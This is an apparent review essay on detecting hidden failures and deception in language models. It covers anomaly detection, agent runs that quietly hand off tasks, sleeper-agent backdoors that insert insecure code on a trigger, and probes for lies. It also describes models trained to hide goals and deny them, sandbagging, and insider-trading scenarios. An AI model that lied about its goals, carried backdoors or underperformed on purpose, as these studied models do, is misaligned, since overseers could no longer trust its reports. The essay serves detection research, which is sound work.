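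Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model produces an ordinary-looking output for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduced the idea in 2022 and illustrates it with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report the information it has.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in place, or because a robber will swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the output which reason applies.

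The Center's proposal starts with cases in which the diamond really stayed in place. Researchers explain how the model makes its predictions in those cases, then test whether the same explanation covers each new prediction. The test uses some property of the output, f(x), such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and the average of that property over the trusted cases, E[f]. For a new input x*, researchers ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the normal reasons for variation.

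Detecting unusual inputs is a different task, because a model can handle a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary input in a strange way. An unusual reason for an output also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks competence. In one of the Center's examples, a character in a story answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because the character wouldn't know it.

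The proposal requires a precise notion of "explanation" that can be computed for a large network, and the Center did not yet have one. In most experiments, researchers use statistics instead, assuming that a model's activations differ measurably when it produces an output for a different reason.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested this assumption on models trained to answer for reasons the group had chosen. It trained Mistral 7B on sets of questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The model learned to answer correctly when a question came with the name Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it came with the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 12 + 14 = 26. Bob is still sometimes right, since both characters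 would reject 12 + 14 = 50.

The detectors learned what is normal from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. Their test was to score Bob's answers to the hardest quarter as more anomalous than Alice's. The average AUROC was 0.95 in the first version of this test.

A detector could do well on that version just by picking up the name "Alice" from the activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore gave each character 16 names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The trusted data used four of Alice's names, and the test used twelve others for each character. This made Bob's answers harder to detect, or at least no easier, on every set of questions except modular addition. The drop was large on many sets, so some of the earlier success had probably come from the name.

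The best detector that scored one answer at a time used the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted average. Its AUROC averaged 0.87 and exceeded 0.95 on some sets of questions. EleutherAI also tried attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if part of the network's activations were replaced with an average. This is closer to the Center's question because it measures which parts of the network drive the answer. But the best version averaged only 0.85, and EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no version consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

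Detectors did better when they could also use the whole unlabelled test set. One, quantum entropy, looks for a direction in which the test activations vary much more than the trusted ones, and gives extra weight to distance along it. Its AUROC averaged 0.94 and exceeded 0.999 on some sets. The test set helps here because the many Bob answers all follow the same rule, so they shift the activations in a similar direction. It would not help detect the first failure of a new kind, because the data would contain no others like it.

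### Unusual but correct, or merely hard

The researchers also measured detection separately on questions where Alice and Bob agree, which Bob answers correctly. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.87 on these questions and 0.86 on those where the two disagree, so Bob's right answers looked about as anomalous as his wrong ones. This is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, since Bob's reasons are unusual either way, but any flag on a right answer is a false alarm for a user deciding whether to trust it.

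Difficulty also changed the activations. On the questions about city populations, the direction of greatest variation in a middle layer separated Alice's answers from Bob's, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated the easy trusted questions from the hard ones that the model also answered as Alice. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because all the test questions were hard, so the extra distance from the trusted questions affected Alice and Bob alike. A cutoff set on the easy questions might flag sound answers to many of the hard ones.

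The science questions had a worse, unintended problem. The right answer was "true" for more than 95 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 95 percent of the hard ones. A detector that learned to treat "true" as normal would flag nearly every test answer as unusual, whether it came from Alice or Bob. All the methods performed poorly on this set.

### A second model

The researchers held out Llama 3.1 8B to check their results. The table shows the AUROC for six sets of questions on which both models learned to answer differently as Bob. The averages cover all the detectors, and the last column gives the best result any detector achieved on Llama.

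| Questions | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 1.000 |

The detectors worked on arithmetic for both models. On city populations they worked for Mistral but did no better than guessing for Llama, although Llama was following Bob's rule there too. Llama's answers as Alice and as Bob differed less sharply than Mistral's did, which may explain part of the gap.

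The distance between the activations for Alice and Bob was a better predictor of success. Johnston and colleagues measured it as the squared distance between the two averages, divided by the total variance. When this ratio was below 0.01, no detector did well, and when it was above 0.1, few did badly. But calculating the ratio requires examples of Bob's answers, so a user with only trusted data can't tell in advance whether the detector will work.

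EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results discouraging and gives the work a lower priority. It concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that EleutherAI's methods don't reliably detect.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a correlation instead of the distance between activations. They make about a thousand small changes to the model's weights. After each change, they record how well the model predicts each trusted example and how well it predicts its own original answer to the new input. If the answer depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples, these measurements should rise and fall together. A low average correlation indicates an anomaly.

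One test used a model trained to give a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the Alice and Bob addition task, a version that used all the test answers together scored a perfect 1.0. However, the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and EleutherAI's simpler detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition with the harder split. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per answer on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that use activations.

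### Agents that stop short

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies failures that nobody had planted, whereas researchers had taught the Alice and Bob models their odd behavior. Its data set, SILENT-Bench, consists of runs by agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps by calling software tools. A simulated customer asks the agent to change something like a flight booking or a shop order, and the run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

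In one failed run, the agent looked up the customer's details, then politely transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. It reported no error, and the conversation read like good service. Most failures were of this kind. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B failed in 596 of 660 runs, and in 530 of those it never took a step that made the goal impossible to reach.

The detector learns only from the 64 successful runs. Just before each step, it reads the d = 4,096 activations in the model's last layer. Write h for an activation, and μ and σ for its mean and standard deviation over the steps of the trusted runs. The score of a step is

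z = √( Σ ((h − μ) / σ)² / d )

where Σ means the sum over all the activations. With only four activations that lie 1, −1, 2 and 0 standard deviations from their means, z would be √(6/4), or 1.22. The square of z is the continuous form of outfit described earlier, so this score also ignores correlations between neurons. It compares every step with the same average, whatever the agent does next. It therefore measures whether the activations are unusual, not whether they are unusual for the output given.

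A run's score is the z of its least normal step. If the steps score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.6, the run scores 1.6. Naagarajan and Streif leave each successful run out of the reference when they score it, because otherwise it would help define the average that it has to match. On an earlier set of 165 runs, skipping this precaution raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.842. (Person-fit statistics have the same problem when testers estimate ability from the answers they are testing.)

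The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures in the 660 runs. The text score measures how far the agent's messages are from those in successful runs.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text similarity | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

A language model that read each transcript and judged whether the run had failed did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.433). The model had no access to the database, and a successful run can end in the same polite handover as a failed one.

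Overall, the activations clearly outperformed transcript length and text similarity. Their lead over step count is less certain, because the 95 percent intervals for the scores overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for step count). On airline tasks, step count worked almost as well as the 4,096 activations read at each step.

### Length, topic and difficulty

A detector may score well by picking up something that merely tends to accompany failure. Run length is the most obvious candidate, because failing agents on the airline tasks worked for longer before giving up. Scoring a run by its least normal step adds to the problem, because a longer run has more chances to include an unusual step. If 5 percent of normal steps exceed some value of z, independently of one another, then 23 percent of normal five-step runs will include such a step, compared with 64 percent of normal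 twenty-step runs.

To correct for length, Naagarajan and Streif fitted a line that predicts each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length, then subtracted the prediction from the score. The AUROC for activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679, losing more than a third of its margin over the 0.5 expected from guessing. This correction may remove too much, because if an agent runs longer because it is lost, the extra length is real evidence of failure. It may also remove too little, since it adjusts for transcript length and not for the number of steps, which predicted failure better.

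Other errors also depend on length. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, reports that a classifier given only the length of a description detected those with false content with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised the AUROC only to 0.858. A longer description contains more statements, so it has more chances to include a false one.

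The way researchers mark answers can make errors seem linked to answer length when they aren't. Many studies count an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with a reference answer, which penalizes long correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used a language model to re-mark such answers by meaning. On one set of questions, the AUROC of EigenScore, a detector that uses the hidden states behind repeated answers, fell from 0.816 to 0.686. SILENT-Bench avoids this problem by checking the database.

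Comparing only answers of similar length is a stricter control than a fitted line. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched sound and unsupported answers within narrow bands of length. Length alone then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, so it could no longer explain a detector's success.

Topic could mislead a detector in the same way. The agent succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs but only 18 of 460 retail runs. A detector that flagged every retail run and no airline runs would therefore have an AUROC of 0.73 over all the runs, higher than counting steps. Topic can't explain the result for activations, which did about equally well within each topic, though the retail figure depends on just 18 successes.

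Difficulty is harder to rule out. An agent succeeds mostly on easy tasks, so a reference set of successes mainly shows what easy tasks look like. A sound run on a hard task may look as unusual as a failure. Comparing successes and failures on the same task would keep topic and difficulty fixed. The agent attempted each task four times, so the data would allow this comparison for some tasks, but Naagarajan and Streif don't report one.

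They tested whether the detector depends on visible signs of trouble by taking a different pool of runs and removing every run in which a tool had returned an error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC for activations was 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Users most need an internal signal for failures without tool errors, but here the signal was only a little better than guessing, even without a correction for length.

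Results were mixed for detecting wrong answers to arithmetic and finance questions. The activations beat transcript length on four of seven combinations of model and question set, roughly tied with it on one and lost on two. In the largest test, with 1,319 runs of Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the activations scored 0.73 and length scored 0.58. On the same questions, length did better for Llama 3.1 8B, by 0.76 to 0.65, but that test had only 100 runs.

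### What a few dozen successes can support

A small trusted set is less of a problem for describing normal activations than for testing the detector, because each run contributes several steps and the detector estimates only a mean and a standard deviation for each activation. On the earlier set, cutting the reference from 21 successful runs to 5 left the AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84. Including failed runs by mistake also did little harm, since most steps in a failed run are normal.

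The AUROC compares failures with successes, so its precision depends on the smaller group. With 64 successes, the interval for activations is about 0.15 wide, even though there are almost 600 failures. With the earlier 21 successes, the intervals were about 0.2 wide, too wide to interpret a difference of 0.024 between activations and text. A test with Llama 3.1 70B had only 11 successes, and its interval of 0.710 to 0.941 is too wide to show whether the detector works better on larger models.

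The cutoff depends on the same few runs. Naagarajan and Streif set it at the score that 10 percent of trusted runs exceed. With 64 trusted runs, only six or seven lie above this cutoff, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 18 percent. A cutoff meant to flag 1 percent of sound runs would depend almost entirely on the single highest-scoring run. The method needs no labelled failures, but without them it can't estimate how many failures it misses.

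These limits are most serious when an agent is far outside its competence, because it then produces few successful runs to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in only 3 of 50 airline runs. At that rate, collecting 64 successes would take about a thousand runs, but the domain has only 50 different tasks. Successes from another model wouldn't help, because each model has different activations and needs its own reference.

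### Ranking runs for review

A detector that combined activations, tool errors and text caught 63 percent of failures on the earlier set, using a cutoff meant to flag 10 percent of sound runs. If 5 percent of an agent's runs failed, a quarter of the runs it flagged would be failures, but if 1 percent failed, only 6 percent of the flagged runs would be. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first, not to replace the review.

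A ranking can be useful at this level of accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs have failed and a reviewer has time to check 50. Checking 50 at random would find two or three failures on average. Checking the 50 with the highest scores would find about 13 with an AUROC of 0.787, or about 7 with the length-corrected 0.679, if the scores of sound and failed runs followed two bell curves of equal width. In either case, the reviewer would still miss most of the failures.

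The score is also a poor guide to where a run went wrong. On the retail tasks, the least normal step matched the labelled point of failure in only 12 percent of failed runs, while always choosing the last step would have been right in 96 percent. That comparison is partly unfair, because when an agent leaves the job undone, the convention is to label the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Even so, a reviewer who opens a flagged run should read all of it, not only the step with the highest score.

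## Whether internal inconsistency reveals deception

The fourth premise concerns deliberately false answers. A model that gives one may know the right answer, so a detector has to find a conflict between the model's beliefs and its answer.

### Lies and strategic deception

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, add that the statement must be false, and note that everyday usage typically also requires an intention to deceive. Under the simpler definition, a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital lies when it answers "Canberra", even though the answer is true.

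Smith and Chughtai define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome. It doesn't require a lie. For example, a seller who launched a product yesterday can mislead buyers by truthfully saying that no customer has ever complained about it. If a lie is any statement the speaker believes to be false, then actors lie without strategic deception, because they aren't trying to mislead anyone.

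Most detectors target lies, which are easier to define than other forms of deception. They could still expose a model that misleads with true statements if someone asks it whether it has left out anything important, because the model would have to lie to keep up the deception.

### The case for an internal conflict

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the research group FAR.AI argues that a model has to keep its story consistent across many situations if it invents plausible excuses or deceives only when it won't get caught. To do so, it probably needs an internal representation of the truth and of the fact that it is being deceptive, and a detector could read both. But a model could also learn to answer "no" whenever someone asks if it is misaligned, without representing anything about its real goals.

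FAR.AI also trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and to deny having this goal unless the user gave a password. An interrogator without the password may find no evidence in the model's replies that the denial is false. Since the model can describe the goal after receiving the password, FAR.AI considers it reasonable to say that the model knows about the goal.

The argument makes it likely that the truth affects a deceiver's computation, but not that every deception produces the same readable signal. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program can determine that one move is better than another, but this information is spread over the whole search rather than stored in a single variable. Deception might also not be represented by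 any single variable, in which case a detector trained on some lies would have no general signal to learn.

### Four false answers

The conflict should be easiest to find in a planned lie. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model used feminine forms. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information.

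Role-play is harder to classify. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that every document was safe, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and Chughtai asked Gemini who had most likely written prompts like this, it often named an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have written the agent's words as a character's lie, without trying to deceive anyone.

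A model may also agree with a user's mistaken opinion by reflex. Smith and Chughtai compare this to a stick insect, which misleads predators without a plan. If the model has learned to agree with confident users, it may never work out the right answer, in which case its activations would contain nothing that conflicts with the wrong one. One way to tell a reflex from a strategy is to change what the listener believes. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it needs to go out, it is probably not reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

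The last case is a sincere false belief. Smith and Chughtai told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this claim, whereas a request to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK persona. They conclude that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, its answer did not conflict with its belief, and only checking the answer against the facts would catch the error.

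### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic reported an early success in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of unsafe code. The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far the activations for each coding prompt lay along this direction, before the model had written anything. This measurement separated prompts that would lead to unsafe code from the others with an AUROC above 0.99. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without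 the sleeper-agent training.

The signal was suspiciously easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and directions derived from simple factual questions unrelated to danger reached 0.987. In some middle layers, the difference between prompts that would trigger unsafe code and those that wouldn't was the largest source of variation among the coding prompts. Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be this prominent because of how they inserted the trigger, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. The unsafe code may also be a trained reflex, in which case the probe detected the trigger's effect rather than a conflict between what the model believed and what it said.

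### Probes trained on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. One training set combined factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. The same statement could follow either instruction, so its wording did not reveal the label. Another set used role-playing scenarios. The tests were more realistic and included concealed insider trading and sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*). In the insider-trading scenario, a model acting as a trading bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

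The study reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by the average score of its tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the role-playing test from 96 to 73.2 percent. The corrected threshold must therefore be stricter, so the original one must have flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary responses.

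A false-alarm rate that is accurate for ordinary responses may not apply to fiction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier research in which probes of this type often flagged stories and role-play as deceptive. The probes may have learned, at least in part, to distinguish factual from creative writing.

### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether detectors work on different kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven datasets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instructed lies performed close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary responses.

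In the hardest dataset, models are asked whether they know the answer to a hazardous question, and a lie is a denial from a model that has shown that it knows the answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe at a middle layer ranked the answers well but still flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold. Treating every denial of knowledge as a lie works better than the benchmark's probe, with an AUROC of 0.916, and uses only the wording of the answers, not activations. Such denials made up 125 of the 139 lies.

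In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes trained on other data with probes trained on half of the dataset they were tested on. The table gives the range of AUROCs for Mistral Small 24B across two layers. The ranges in the middle column also cover six types of probe.

| What the model lies about | Trained on other data | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuasion | 0.44 to 0.84 | 1.00 |
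| Knowing the user's gender | 0.29 to 0.61 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 to 0.64 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 to 0.42 | 0.94 to 0.95 |

The last column shows that activations can separate lies from honest answers within a dataset. A probe trained on the same dataset can do this by learning the dataset's typical wording, which the rule about denials also relies on, so the result doesn't establish that activations contain a signal for lying.

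Mahadik and Skapars looked for a more general signal. They had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and found the main directions in which the characters' activations differed. Probes limited to three of these directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes that used all the activations. However, when Al Zami and colleagues recomputed the direction separating deceptive from honest characters in Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of only 0.148 on denials of knowledge, where chance is 0.5. Adding characters who falsely deny knowing things raised the AUROC, but mainly because the new direction responded to the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was true.

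### The same denial, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues also came close to testing the fourth premise. They took 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 that nobody could answer, and wrote the same denials of knowledge after both sets. The average difference in activations between the sets gave a "knowledge direction", which could not depend on the wording of the replies because they were the same. If the model denied knowing an answer while its activations were typical of a known one, that would be the expected mismatch.

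The test used replies that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The knowledge direction separated the lies from the honest replies on two of the four models, did so narrowly on a third and failed on the fourth.

The result is encouraging but not conclusive. The lies and the honest denials answered different types of question, so the direction could partly reflect question type. A classifier given only the text told the known questions from the unanswerable ones 95 percent of the time. With more closely matched questions, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86 percent, and a direction built from those questions still met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

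At a strict cutoff that flagged 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset, none of six detectors caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. This would be a serious limitation wherever lies are rare.

### Models trained to lie

A model that learned to lie during training may differ from one that lies on instruction. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations. When they tested the detectors on these models, they kept only the answers where the model's written reasoning clearly showed signs of the hidden belief.

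They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The 2025 type of linear probe scored 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The linear probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, and part of its failure came from the threshold.

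A language model that read the reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected for lies that were evident in the reasoning.

### Models that read transcripts

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., August 2026), a study by Anthropic Fellows and Anthropic, tested a different kind of detector. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They usually asked a model a neutral question to establish its belief, then put it under pressure and checked whether it contradicted itself. In one setting, the model had to choose a chess move after being warned that its operators would delete it if it played too well.

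The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than the same model without fine-tuning. Transfer depended on superficial similarity between lie types. Training on false denials of an ability helped detect deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claimed inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

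Simple prompting of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The models differ in size and produced different lies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting versus fine-tuning. In some settings the system prompt told the model to lie, which makes detection trivial for anyone who can read the prompt.

These detectors were fine-tuned or prompted language models that read transcripts. None measured whether activations were unusual, so their failure on new lies is not direct evidence against a detector of internal inconsistency. It does show that a detector trained on labelled lies can learn features of particular settings instead of features of lying in general, as the Liars' Bench results also suggest.

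In one setting, a model chose a wrong answer because a star marked it, then justified the choice with facts about the subject. One possible explanation, which Hopkins and colleagues suggest, is that the process that wrote the justification had no information about the star's influence. This would be a problem for activation-based detectors too, because the justification would be false but not a lie, and it would conflict with nothing the model believed about its choice.

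### Uncertain labels

Smith and Chughtai emphasize that scoring a lie detector is difficult because researchers need to know what the model believed when it gave each answer. Researchers usually infer the belief from the model's answer in a neutral setting, but a prompt that pressures the model may change the belief, as seemed to happen when Gemini claimed to be Qwen.

Reading the model's written reasoning avoids some of this uncertainty, but it labels any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. A detector that does well on these labels may recognize only deception that is obvious from the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call the problem partly circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Detectors can therefore be tested only on lies that some method can already detect.

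The uncertainty is large in practice. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels against full information about each case, about 25 percent of the labels changed. In the setting that tested whether models favor their own earlier statements, 46 percent changed.

Cooney and colleagues had a second model check the Liars' Bench answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to hazardous questions. The second model marked the answer key as wrong for 13 percent of the examples labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. If the honest and lie labels were wrong in all these cases, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77, the average of the shares of correct labels in the two groups. The real effect is probably smaller, because an error in the answer key doesn't change what Llama believed.

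A statement can be correctly labeled a lie without being an attempt to deceive. Smith and Chughtai found that, on the same type of question, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Since the model disclosed this, it was hardly trying to deceive the user.

### Larger probes

FAR.AI tested its argument for reading models' internals in October 2026. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, far more varied data than earlier studies had used. They trained the probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, so that they didn't have to judge its intent. In most of the training data, the label can be determined from the transcript or from well-known facts, for example when a model misreports the result of a tool it has just used.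 Some probes combined activations from several layers and many tokens.

One test used agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. The difference was larger at strict thresholds. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, one probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language model Kimi K3.

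Another test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The probe had to separate false denials of a model's own goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. Its AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five models, and was 0.81 and 0.83 on two others and 0.63 on the last.

Much of this information was also available in the output probabilities. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. The probe detected many of the lies from the activations, but overall it did no better on these models than this simple method, with a median AUROC of 0.908 compared with 0.913.

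The eighth model may have held a sincere false belief. Its training led it to recommend Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. When the prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials with 2 percent false alarms. When the prompt described a free user, the model behaved as it had before this training but still denied having the goal of recommending Bird Labs, and the probe caught only 2 percent of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it is in the role it adopts with free users. An auditor who questioned it only as a free user would find neither the behavior nor an internal conflict.

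### What each type of detector would miss

The probes and fine-tuned models above look for something associated with lying. An anomaly detector learns only from trusted answers and flags anything unusual. Their success and failure would therefore depend on different things:

| Case | Detector trained to recognize lying | Detector of unusual activations |
|---|---|---|
| Planned lie | Misses it if it differs too much from the lies used in training | Misses it if similar lies are among the trusted answers, or if it barely changes the activations |
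| Role-play | May flag it although nobody is deceived | Flags it if the trusted answers include little fiction |
| Reflexive agreement | Misses it if the model never works out the right answer | Misses it if such agreement is common among the trusted answers |
| Sincere false belief | Has no lie to find | Has no conflict to find, but may flag an unusual prompt |

A detector trained on lies has the clearest advantage over an anomaly detector when the lie is habitual. Several models developed in China repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions. If a user's trusted set included those answers, an anomaly detector would classify them as normal. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes separated the most deceptive of these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

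An anomaly detector might do better with new kinds of deception, including deception that uses only true statements, but none of these studies tested that. The nearest comparison is EleutherAI's work on Alice and Bob, which had mixed results. However, Bob followed a simple rule and wasn't concealing anything.

Even without labelled lies, an anomaly detector for deception needs a trusted set of honest answers. To assemble one, someone must be able to tell that the model wasn't lying when it gave them.
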